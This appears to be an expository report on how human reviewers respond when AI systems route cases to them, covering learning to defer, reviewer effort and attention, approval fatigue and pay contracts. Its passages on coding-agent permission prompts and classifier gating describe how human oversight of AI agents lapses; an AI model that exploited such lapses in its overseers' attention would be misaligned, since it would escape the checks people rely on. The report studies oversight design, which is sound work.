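# How human reviewers respond when AI systems send them cases: effort, honest reporting and attention

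## How cases reach human reviewers and what reviewers can change

Many organisations use an AI system to judge cases and a person to check some of its judgements. The cases may be photographs that need labels, X-rays, social-media posts, scientific papers, or commands that a software agent is about to run. For example, a company's AI might label 1,000 photographs a day and get 20 wrong. The company does not know which 20, so it employs a person to check some of the labels. How many of the errors that person finds depends partly on which photographs they are shown and partly on how they respond to the system. Someone who knows that 98% of the labels are right may look less closely, or stop looking.

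In this report, a reviewer is a person who judges cases, or checks an AI's output, in a system that also uses an AI. The designer sets the rules for which cases go to reviewers, what reviewers see and what they earn. The AI error rate, p, is the share of cases on which the AI's output is wrong. At the photograph company, p is 20 in 1,000, or 0.02.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the first arrangement, the AI decides most cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. A routing rule determines which cases go to the reviewer. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service with two simple routing rules. One sends a prediction to a person when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, and the other sends a random percentage of all predictions as an audit. Computer scientists study a more elaborate version called learning to defer, in which software learns from data when to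 hand over a case. The standard measure of the AI's share of decisions is coverage, the percentage of cases it decides without human help (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026, *Too Much of the Same*).

At a coverage of 90 per cent, the photograph company's reviewer receives about 100 queries, or requests for a judgment, a day. Suppose the routing rule is good and those 100 photographs include 15 of the 20 errors. About one in seven of the photographs the reviewer sees then has a wrong label, and the other five errors go out unreviewed. The designer must also decide what the reviewer sees on the screen. The system may show a deferral notice, which tells the reviewer that the AI has declined to decide the case, and it may show or withhold the AI's own estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, treat routing and disclosure as one design problem, since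 what a person does with a case depends on both.

In the second arrangement, the AI proposes and the person checks everything. Data labelling often works this way. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes a process in which a model supplies a provisional label and a human annotator verifies or corrects it. The photograph reviewer would now see all 1,000 labels, and one in 50 would be wrong. Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, began with the same arrangement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which the company's agent, Claude Code, asks for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file.

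A product can change how cases reach its users. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default on several plans, so that a classifier (a separate automated check) examines each action. Actions that pass go ahead. When the classifier blocks one, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for each approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) cites as one reason for the change that users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve most of them too.

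In the third arrangement, the person reviews only some parts of a case. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* explains that a designer can choose a field on a scanned form, such as "Full name", and call for a human when the AI reads that field with low confidence or cannot find it. The reviewer then checks the fields that triggered the review, and the AI's reading of the rest may remain unchanged.

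Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply the idea to scientific peer review. They split the judgment of a paper into ten aspects, including originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence. A language model scores all ten, and a human reviewer judges perhaps three. Their rule favours aspects where human judgments vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict, and where this variation helps predict the paper's overall score. They tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using human judgments that a language model extracted from existing reviews. No reviewers were queried, so they had no chance to adapt to the rule.

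### Effort, attention and report

Effort is the time and work a reviewer chooses to put into a case. A content moderator who receives a post accusing a politician of fraud can judge it from the wording in five seconds, or open the linked article and spend two minutes reading. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this kind of choice. Its reviewers look at warning signs in a task and in the AI's draft, and scrutinise only the drafts whose apparent risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when the queue is congested, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the tasks behind it. When these reviewers leave a draft unscrutinised, they have seen any warning signs and decided that another check is not worth the delay.

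Attention is the capacity to notice what matters in a case, and it may lapse without the reviewer choosing to let it. For example, a programmer might approve sixty harmless commands in an afternoon, then skim the sixty-first and approve it without taking in that it deletes a database. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users approve prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention.

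The report is what the reviewer tells the system, which may differ from what the reviewer believes. Suppose a system averages the reviewer's estimate with the AI's and removes a post if the average exceeds 50 per cent. The AI puts the chance that the post breaks the rules at 30 per cent and the reviewer believes it is 60. An honest report gives an average of 45, and the post stays up. A reviewer who wants it gone can report 90, which brings the average to 60. Agarwal and colleagues leave out of their study any system that first collects the human's assessment and then combines it with the AI's, partly because its designer would have to account for this kind of exaggeration. Copying is a plainer case of misreporting. The reviewer submits the AI's output as their own judgment without checking it, which saves effort but misleads the designer, who takes the answer for a second opinion.

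Deliberately skipping a check and involuntarily losing attention can look identical from outside, since both let the error through. Safety engineers have long distinguished the two. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, divides human failures into errors, which are unintended, and violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Writers on automation are less consistent. In the review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency is a problem of attention that arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Le and Kunz, in *When Humans Stop Thinking* (2026), use "AI complacency" to mean employees' tendency to intentionally skip checking AI-generated content. A finding about "complacency" may therefore concern either lapses or choices, which need different remedies. Higher pay or the threat of sanctions can change a decision to skip a check,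 but it is much less clear that either can keep a tired person alert through a hundredth prompt.

An experiment that Anthropic reports shows how hard it is to tell from data whether reviewers are tired or have learned to expect harmless prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce that decline, but so would a sensible-looking inference, since 50 harmless prompts are some evidence that the next will be harmless and not worth reading.

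In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed but only 3 per cent of its permission requests, which suggests that people choose what to review closely. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another, so the gap overstates the difference in how closely they reviewed the two.

### What reviewers can anticipate

Reviewers often know, or can work out, a good deal about the system that sends them cases, including how often cases will arrive. A reviewer who expects one case an hour may do other work in between and start each case unprepared, while one who expects a hundred has to decide in advance how to divide the time among them.

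Reviewers may also know that a case reached them for a reason, which changes what they should believe before they look at it. Imagine 100 statements for fact-checking, of which 50 are true. The AI settles 30 as false, is wrong about one, and sends the other 70 to a reviewer. Of those 70, 49 are true, so the chance that a statement is true has risen from 50 per cent in the original pile to 70 per cent. A reviewer who knows the routing rule can use that fact even if the system shows nothing else. Agarwal and colleagues include this reaction in their calculations and point out that earlier work on dividing cases between people and algorithms left out both this reaction and changes in effort.

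Reviewers can get the inference wrong. Pesenti and colleagues first showed that common deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of whichever class was rare in the training data. They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90 per cent smooth galaxies and one saw 10 per cent. All groups had the same instructions, and none learned during the task whether their answers were right.

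Participants classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies correctly when the set was balanced, but only 62 per cent when nearly all the galaxies were smooth. The most likely explanation is that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the groups with unbalanced sets, the longer the run before a participant switched answers, the more often the switch was a mistake, though Pesenti and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. Accuracy held steady from the first images to the last, which counts against fatigue, and the chance of a bonus gave participants a reason to make an effort. The errors therefore probably came from a mistaken belief about what the system sends, rather than from saving effort or a lapse of attention.

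Finally, reviewers may foresee which questions the system will ask. When limited to three aspects per paper, the main rule that Tan and colleagues tested selected the same three every time: the rigour of claims and evidence, originality, and significance. A reviewer working under such a rule would soon notice, and could stop checking reproducibility or the treatment of related work. Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random fraction of papers, mainly to catch AI errors on aspects that reviewers were not asked about. These reviews would also make the questions harder to predict.

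### Hidden effort and a small model

A designer can rarely see effort directly. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long participants spent on each statement, whether they clicked a search link, and whether they reported using an outside source. A reviewer who knows that the company pays for these signs of effort can leave a page open or click a link without reading. Effort is also hard to infer from results. At the photograph company, a reviewer who copies all 1,000 labels submits 980 correct answers, and one who works hard enough to find half the errors submits 990. If the designer rechecks 50 of the day's answers, that sample will contain an average of one error if the reviewer copied the labels and half an error if the reviewer worked hard.

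So the designer has to influence effort indirectly. The designer can change how reviewers are paid, including through accuracy-based pay, which depends only on whether their final answers are correct. The designer can also check reviewers by slipping in known-answer cases, where the designer already has the right answer and leaves the AI's output as it is, or planted errors, where the designer has made sure that the displayed AI output is wrong. Finally, the designer can change the information reviewers get, for instance by hiding the AI's answer until they have given their own.

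A small model makes it possible to compare these means. It comes from an illustration that Yin and colleagues use, and it fits the arrangement in which the AI proposes and the person checks. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 (copy the AI's output) and 1 (check it completely). If the AI's output is wrong, the reviewer catches and corrects the error with probability

q(e) = e.

Effort costs the reviewer, in dollars per case,

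c(e) = e²/2.

Each further bit of care therefore costs more than the last: going from no effort to 0.5 costs 12.5 cents, and going from 0.5 to 1 costs another 37.5 cents. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs, which has probability p, and the reviewer then misses the error, which has probability 1 − e. Final accuracy is therefore

1 − p(1 − e).

With p = 0.02 and e = 0.5 this gives 0.99, the 990 correct answers of the conscientious reviewer above.

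The model is greatly simplified, since it assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct label to a wrong one, never tires and knows p exactly. Yin and colleagues prove their general results under looser conditions, in which each extra unit of effort adds more cost, and improves the chance of catching an error by less, than the one before. If the AI sends reviewers only the cases it is unsure about, and shows its output on them, p has to be the error rate among those cases, which would be 0.15 at the photograph company.

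### Three views of the reviewer

Proposals for designing such systems rest on different assumptions about the reviewer. One view is that the designer can measure a reviewer's accuracy and should send each case to the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to get it right. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a second view, from research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that reviewers save effort when errors are rare, so the designer must pay them to check, and pay them more as the AI improves. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) bases its method on a third view, that every case sent to a person affects how well that person judges the next, so the designer must limit how many cases are sent.

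## The view that reviewers' accuracy can be measured and cases routed to fit it

The argument for this view starts from the fact that people and AI systems make mistakes on different cases. At the photograph company, the AI labels 98 per cent of photographs correctly. Suppose that a person working unaided labels 95 per cent correctly, whether the photographs are easy or hard. Although the AI is more accurate overall, the company would still gain by sending the person the 100 photographs each day on which the AI's confidence is lowest, because the AI labels only 85 per cent of those correctly. The person can be expected to label 95 of them correctly, which would raise the daily total from 980 correct labels to 990.

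To find that gain, the designer needs to know who is more accurate on which cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) recounts a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining a person with an AI generally cannot beat both of them if it uses only their overall accuracies. Many organisations already hold the necessary records: past cases, the person's answers and the right answers. A large part of the view's appeal is that it requires no theory of what reviewers want or when they get tired.

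### Learning to defer

David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They compared it with rejection learning, in which a model hands over cases where its prediction is uncertain, regardless of who receives them. A model that learns to defer also accounts for the person's strengths and weaknesses, so it may keep a hard case if the person would be more likely to get it wrong. At every rate of deferral, learning to defer classified more cases correctly than rejection learning did, and the best versions outperformed both the person and an ordinary classifier working alone.

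The underlying calculation is short. For a case x, let m(x) be the chance that the AI is right and h(x) the chance that the person is. Asking the person costs k, in the same units, so k = 0.02 means that a query is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. A routing rule r sets r(x) = 1 if the case goes to the person and r(x) = 0 if the AI decides. The designer wants the rule with the lowest expected cost:

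E[(1 − r(x))(1 − m(x)) + r(x)(1 − h(x) + k)].

The first term is the chance of an error on a case the AI keeps. The second is the chance of an error on a case the person gets, plus the cost of asking. Since the designer can choose r(x) separately for each case, the cost is lowest when a case goes to the person if

h(x) − k > m(x),

and otherwise stays with the AI. With k = 0.02, the doubtful photographs go to the person, because 0.93 is more than 0.85. The other 900 stay with the AI, which gets more than 99 per cent of them right.

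Nobody observes h(x) or m(x) directly. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to learn a routing rule from samples of the person's decisions. Their method trains a classifier to label cases and a rejector to decide when to hand one over. Errors are hard to minimise directly because a small change in the model usually changes no labels, so they minimise a smoother substitute. They prove that this substitute is consistent, meaning that with enough data it leads to the same rule as minimising errors directly. Later work, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends the method to several experts, each with their own costs.

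This view assumes that a reviewer's accuracy, h(x), depends only on the person and the case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) states the assumption explicitly: "An expert is a fixed predictor". Such an expert gives the same answer whether a case arrives alone or as the ninetieth query of the day, and whether or not the AI has already handled the easy cases. If reviewers respond to the routing rule r, their accuracy is instead h(x; r). The designer then can't route each case independently, because sending one more may change the reviewer's accuracy on all the others.

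### Routing parts of a case

Tan and colleagues apply the same thinking within a case, to the ten aspects of a scientific paper. Their rule estimates what a human judgment on one aspect would add to the AI's assessments. It first uses those assessments to predict the human score on the aspect. The part of the human score that this prediction misses is the residual. Let v be the variance of the residual across papers, and b the weight it carries in predicting the paper's overall score. If the relationships are linear and the designer wants the smallest squared error, the value of asking about that aspect alone is

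b² × v.

Suppose clarity has a residual variance of 0.01 and a weight of 2, while rigour has a residual variance of 0.04 and a weight of 3. Asking about clarity would reduce the expected squared error by 0.04, and asking about rigour would reduce it by 0.36. A large gap between the AI's score and the human's doesn't by itself justify asking. If the AI rates every paper's originality 0.2 too high, the designer can subtract 0.2, and asking a human would add no information.

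To test the rule, Tan and colleagues predicted the average reviewer score for each ICLR paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for a score directly, the mean absolute error (the average distance between the predicted and real scores) was about 1.87 points. A ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, had an error of 0.711 using GPT-5-mini's assessments of the ten aspects. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475. Human judgments on all ten aspects, without the AI's assessments, gave an error of 0.481.

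Three well-chosen human judgments, combined with a cheap AI's view of all ten aspects, did about as well as ten human judgments. Their errors, 0.475 and 0.481, differ by less than the margin of error. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the AI, the combination did slightly worse, at 0.510 against 0.497. The choice of aspects mattered a good deal. With GPT-5-mini, the error was 0.551 for three aspects picked at random and 0.545 for the three on which human and AI seemed most likely to disagree.

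Those figures use the average judgments of all of a paper's reviewers, typically three or four people. A system designed to save effort would more likely ask only one. A single reviewer's judgments on all ten aspects gave errors of 0.685 to 0.718, depending on the set-up. Combining the AI's assessments with the same reviewer's judgments on two aspects gave lower errors in every set-up, from 0.632 to 0.708, because the AI's assessments reduced the effect of noise in one person's opinion.

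However, the test was retrospective and took its human judgments from full reviews for the 2019 and 2021 conferences, whose writers didn't know that only some aspects would count. Someone who has just checked the experiments and the related work may judge originality better than someone who was asked for a few sentences on three aspects. The shorter task might also leave reviewers more time for each judgment, or lead them to ignore everything else once they could predict the questions. Tan and colleagues call their human data a proxy and want a study with real reviewers before any consequential use.

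Another weakness of the proxy is that the same person wrote each review and gave its score, so the text may predict the score better than an independent judgment would. To check this, they used the judgments from one review to predict the average score given by the paper's other reviewers. Using three aspects still gave 88.7 to 94.5 per cent of the improvement over the AI alone that using all ten gave, but the whole improvement was now only 0.016 to 0.043 points.

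The rule also never selected ethics and societal impact. Only 1.6 to 3.8 per cent of reviews discussed it, so the human scores barely varied, and a rule based on variance assigns almost no value to such an aspect, however serious the rare problem may be. Tan and colleagues recommend that conferences always have a human judge it, which requires one more query.

### Measuring accuracy inside the working system

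Defenders of this view have a good answer to the objection that reviewers adapt. The designer can measure reviewers' accuracy in the working system, after they have adapted. If reviewers check less carefully when the AI seems confident, they will get more of those cases wrong, and their measured accuracy will reflect those errors. The designer doesn't need to know whether the cause was laziness, tiredness or misplaced trust.

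Agarwal and colleagues turn this answer into a method for yes-or-no questions. Their AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true, so about 70 per cent of the statements it puts at 0.7 are true. The designer shows people x, lets them investigate, and records V(x), the share of statements they then classify correctly. The AI alone would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The designer should send a case to a person where V(x) is higher than that, and leave it with the AI where V(x) is lower. V is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that a designer who knows it needs no further facts about reviewers' beliefs, biases or effort to find the best design.

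This assumes that the AI's message affects people's accuracy only through x. People told "0.7" must do as well, on average, as people told "either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances". The assumption still allows effort to vary with x. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it holds for a rational reviewer who sees x and then weighs effort against the gain in accuracy. Their proof requires that what the reviewer learns from a given amount of effort depends on the message only through x.

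The designer can also use V to decide how much to reveal. In the experiment described below, people were right about 73 per cent of the time when shown 0.24, and 79 per cent when shown 0.81. If the system combined equal numbers of those cases under one message, it would have to show about 0.53, and people shown that figure were right only about 63 per cent of the time. Because V curves upwards like this, it is best to show the exact figure. If strong AI signals made people put in much less effort, V could curve downwards, and a vaguer message would work better.

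The experiment had two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia while seeing an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the same as the AI's 73.3 per cent, but their accuracy relative to the AI again varied by case. At x = 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people got 62 per cent right. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI, mainly because they gave too much weight to their own findings. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when x was 1 than when it was 0.5.

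From these results Agarwal and colleagues predicted how five policies would perform, and in September 2024 they tested them on 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
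| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without an estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

They recommend the first policy, in which the AI decides alone when x is below 0.33 or above 0.69. This policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well between the AI and people, since hiding the AI's estimate from people on the cases they received made no statistically clear difference.

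Allowing for reviewers' beliefs can change the forecast considerably. Suppose a system accepts every statement with x above 0.58 as true and sends the rest to people without an estimate. If people judge each of those statements as accurately as they did when they judged everything, they will get 61.2 per cent right. If they allow for the removal of the likely true statements, V predicts 65.3 per cent. Both figures are predictions, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't run this system.

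The method's predictions were most clearly wrong for people who decided everything unaided. They did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people, which breaks the assumption slightly. The assumption breaks more seriously when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. A doctor who reads a blood test, then hears from an AI that used the same test, may count the test twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this double counting in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They find that when the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI can make the doctor's decisions worse, and that the designer should withhold it until the AI improves.

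The experiment was also an undemanding test of whether measurement can account for changes in effort, because showing people the AI's estimate reduced the measures of effort by only about a tenth. It also did little harm to the quality of the information they found themselves. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work on recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40 per cent.

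### The loop between routing and accuracy

A designer who has measured reviewers' accuracy will want to use the figures to improve the routing. But the new rule changes which cases reviewers receive. This may again change how hard they work, and therefore the accuracy that the designer measured.

Suppose the reviewer at the photograph company now sees the AI's labels and corrects them. The day's photographs fall into three piles: 100 doubtful ones with 15 wrong labels, 100 middling ones with 4, and 800 easy ones with 1. The screen doesn't show which pile a photograph comes from. Assume, for illustration, that the reviewer looks harder when errors are common, so that the share of errors caught is four times the error rate in the queue. With k = 0.02, a pile is worth sending if the reviewer catches more than two errors per 100 photographs.

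The company begins with the doubtful pile. The error rate in the queue is 15 per cent, so the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, which is 9 out of 15. At that rate the reviewer would catch 2.4 of the 4 errors in the middling pile. That is more than two, so the company adds that pile and expects to catch 11.4 errors a day in total.

The queue now holds 200 photographs with 19 errors, a rate of 9.5 per cent. The reviewer adapts and catches only 38 per cent of the errors, or about 7.2. The company is paying for twice as many queries and catching fewer errors. When it measures again, the reviewer is catching only 1.5 errors in the middling pile, so the company stops sending that pile. The catch rate then returns to 60 per cent, which makes the middling pile look worth sending again.

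Re-estimation never settles in this example, but it can when the responses are gentler. Suppose the company adjusts the number of photographs gradually. Let a be the measured catch rate, S(a) the number of photographs the company sends when it believes that rate, and A(S) the rate the reviewer then achieves. Each round replaces a with A(S(a)), and the process has settled when the two are equal. If the company starts close to such a point, it will converge on it when

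|A′(S) × S′(a)| < 1.

For errors to shrink over time, an estimate that is one percentage point too high must make the next measurement off by less than one point. Suppose that an extra point in the measured catch rate leads the company to send 20 more photographs, and each extra photograph lowers the true rate by 0.03 points. A one-point error then becomes a 0.6-point error in the other direction, and later rounds shrink it further. If each photograph lowers the rate by 0.06 points instead, the error grows by a fifth every round. The company could fix this by moving only halfway from the old estimate to the new one, which would cut the error to a tenth of its size each round.

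Even a rule that has settled may be a bad one. If the company sends a random part of the middling pile, the figures settle when it sends about 29 of those 100 photographs. The reviewer then catches half of the errors in the photographs sent, which is exactly two per 100 middling photographs, so the company sees no reason to send more or fewer. But the reviewer catches only about 8.1 errors a day, compared with 9 when the company sent the doubtful pile alone. The company has counted the errors caught in the middling pile but not the extra errors the reviewer now misses in the doubtful one.

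The method of Agarwal and colleagues suggests solving this by showing the reviewer the AI's error rate for each photograph's pile. If effort then depends only on the displayed rate, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors in the doubtful pile and 16 per cent in the middling pile, whatever else is in the queue. A short trial would show that the middling pile yields about 0.6 catches per 100 photographs, and the company would leave that pile to the AI. If the company would rather hide the error rates, it can measure catch rates at a range of displayed error rates and use them to predict the catch rate at a pooled error rate of 9.5 per cent before it changes anything.

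Factors other than the displayed rate may also matter. Reviewers may tire as queries mount up, which fatigue-aware routing is designed to account for. A deferral notice may itself change how hard they look, and researchers have to test this by experiment. A better AI may also change what a given estimate means to the person who sees it. Agarwal and colleagues use their 2024 measurements of V to work out the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, which gets 86.4 per cent of the statements right with web search. They calculate that people should now receive 13.9 per cent of statements, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, and that this would add less than half a percentage point to Sol's accuracy.

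That calculation assumes that people shown 0.5 by Sol would do as well as people shown 0.5 by GPT-4o. But in the experiment, the participants had web access and GPT-4o did not. When Sol has already searched the web and still gives 0.5, a person running a similar search may find little to add. The true gain from asking people could therefore be even smaller than calculated.

The experiment also could not show how people review after months of working through the same queue. Participants judged eight statements under each policy in the second stage, and they saw the right answer after each one, which few reviewers do at work. A company could find out by assigning its reviewers at random to different routing rules, giving them time to form habits, and then comparing the remaining errors and the cost under each rule. It would need the right answers for a sample of all cases, including those the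 AI decides alone.

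## The view that reviewers save effort and must be paid to check

Economists offer an explanation for why reviewers adapt to an AI as they do. Checking takes effort, and it benefits the reviewer only when the AI has made a mistake, so someone who expects few mistakes has little reason to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school described the resulting problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). As the AI improves, a company must pay more to keep people checking, and it may end up worse off than it was with a less accurate AI.

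On this view, reviewers are alert and know how good the AI is, but they skip checks because they gain too little from checking to justify the effort. A company that accepts this view will change what it pays for before it tries training or reminders.

### What accuracy-based pay costs

In the small model introduced earlier, a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a share e of the AI's errors, at a cost of e²/2 dollars per case. Suppose the company pays R dollars for each correct final answer. After subtracting the cost of effort, the reviewer expects to earn

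R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and costs the reviewer at the rate e. The reviewer therefore works harder until the two are equal, which gives

e = pR,

up to the maximum of 1. The error rate multiplies the reward because effort changes the answer only on cases the AI gets wrong. A company that wants e = 0.5, so that reviewers catch half the errors, has to set R at 0.5/p. Its expected payment per case is the reward times the accuracy:

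(0.5/p) × (1 − 0.5p) = 0.5/p − 0.25.

That comes to $4.75 when the AI errs on 10 per cent of cases and $49.75 when it errs on 1 per cent.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Expected pay per case | Pay per case for copying | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $95 |
| 2% | $25 | $24.75 | $24.50 | $2,475 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 | $9,950 |

With an AI error rate of 2 per cent, the photograph company would spend $24,750 a day to correct ten labels. Very little of that pays for effort, which costs the reviewer only 12.5 cents a case in every row. A reviewer who copied every label would earn almost as much as one who checked, since the AI gets most answers right by itself. To offer another 25 cents a case for checking, the company has to pay $24.50 a case for answers it would have had anyway.

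AI can also make careful work more expensive to buy when low effort is no more likely to succeed than before. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study a worker who chooses between high effort, which always produces good output, and low effort, which produces it with probability q. If wages cannot fall below zero, the firm must pay at least

(cost of high effort − cost of low effort)/(1 − q)

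for good output, or the worker will choose low effort. For a reviewer who can copy, 1 − q is the AI error rate, so this is the same division by p.

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. They base this on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support. For example, AI might reduce the cost of low effort from 30 cents to 5 and the cost of high effort from 80 cents to 70. The gap between the two costs then grows from 50 cents to 65. With q at 0.9, the necessary payment rises from $5.00 to $6.50, although both kinds of work have become easier. The firm may respond by redesigning the job around low effort and low pay. In their model, this can happen even when careful work would create more total value, and it can leave both the worker and the firm worse off than they were without AI.

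### Whether a better payment rule would help

Paying the same amount for each correct answer is crude. A company could instead pay only reviewers with very high accuracy, and Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about how much this can help. The first covers linear pay, which rises by a fixed amount with each correct answer. To keep a risk-neutral reviewer (one who cares only about average earnings) above a chosen level of effort, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Yin and colleagues describe Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

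The other theorem covers every rule that bases pay only on which answers are correct, provided that another correct answer never reduces the pay. It allows bonuses, thresholds and lotteries. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the expected payment must be at least

C × log(1/p),

which still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though far more slowly than 1/p.

The small model shows where the logarithm comes from. Let w(x) be the expected pay of a reviewer whose accuracy is x. At e = 0.5 accuracy is 1 − p/2, and a little more effort raises it at the rate p. Effort is worth its cost at that point only if p × w′(1 − p/2) is at least 0.5. Since 1 − x is p/2 there, this means that

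w′(x) ≥ 0.25/(1 − x).

Pay must therefore rise more and more steeply as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Adding up these slopes from an accuracy of 50 per cent gives a minimum expected payment of 0.25 × ln(1/p). That is about 58 cents a case when p is 10 per cent, $1.15 when it is 1 per cent and $1.73 when it is 0.1 per cent. These are lower bounds, and the theorem does not prove that any contract achieves them.

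The proof also requires a single payment rule to sustain the effort at every possible error rate. If the company knows p, it can write a contract for that value, and the bound doesn't apply. Suppose p is 1 per cent and the company offers about $82 for getting all 100 cases in a batch right. A reviewer who copies has a 37 per cent chance of the bonus, and one who works at e = 0.5 has a 61 per cent chance. That difference makes 0.5 the best choice, and the company pays about 50 cents a case instead of $49.75. If p falls to 0.1 per cent, a bonus of about $824 for getting all 1,000 cases right has the same effect, again for about 50 cents a case, so the cost per case no longer grows as the AI improves.

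Such a contract has serious drawbacks. The company must find out whether all 100 answers are right, which may cost more than the original review. A conscientious reviewer has a 39 per cent chance of earning nothing for the whole batch, and a reviewer who notices a mistake halfway through has no reason to continue. The company also needs a good estimate of p. If it offers $82 for 100 cases and the AI's true error rate is 0.1 per cent, reviewers who know this will reduce their effort from 0.5 to about 0.07.

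Known-answer cases make it cheaper to measure accuracy, but they don't reduce what the company must pay reviewers to check. The company doesn't alter the AI's output on these cases, so a reviewer who copies a 99 per cent accurate AI gets 99 per cent of them right. If one case in ten has a known answer and the company pays only for those, a reviewer's effort is one-tenth as likely to earn a reward, so the reward must be ten times as large. The expected payment is still $49.75.

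Yin and colleagues also count agreement checks, which pay a reviewer for giving the same answer as a colleague, as a form of accuracy-based pay. If both people see the same AI output, these checks can work even worse than paying for correct answers. Suppose the AI has made an error and the colleague catches half of such errors. A reviewer who corrects the error will match the colleague half the time, and so will a reviewer who misses it, so the effort earns no extra pay. If the colleague usually copies the AI, a reviewer who corrects errors will earn less than one who also copies, because two people who copy the same output always agree.

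All these rules leave the AI's natural error rate unchanged, but the remedy Yin and colleagues propose changes it by planting errors.

### Fines, pride and liability

The argument also assumes that a reviewer can never end up owing money. If the company could fine the reviewer D dollars for each wrong final answer, effort would be pD, so a fine of $5 would produce e = 0.5 at an error rate of 10 per cent, and a fine of $50 would do so at 1 per cent. In both cases the reviewer expects to pay 25 cents in fines per case and puts in effort worth 12.5 cents. A flat fee of 37.5 cents would cover both, and the company would get back an average of 25 cents in fines, so its net cost would be 12.5 cents a case, however accurate the AI is.

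Fines remove the paradox, but they may be impossible to collect. At an error rate of 1 per cent, one missed error would cost the reviewer the fees from 133 cases. At 0.1 per cent, the fine would have to be $500. Few people would accept such terms for labelling photographs, and many could not pay.

Reviewers may also want to do the job well for its own sake, and the effect on effort depends on what they value. If catching an error gives a reviewer satisfaction worth v dollars, effort is p(R + v), which still falls towards zero as errors become rare. If the reviewer instead dislikes submitting work unread, and each unit of effort relieves g dollars' worth of that discomfort, effort is pR + g, which stays above g however rare errors become. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, argues that professional norms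 alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That follows if the norms reward catching errors, but not if they reward checking itself.

Doctors and engineers can lose more than their pay, because someone they harm may sue them. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2025), De Chiara, Manna and Singh compare two rules for who pays when a third party is harmed. Under operator liability, the person who uses the AI pays. Under developer liability, the company that built the AI pays if the user followed the AI's recommendation.

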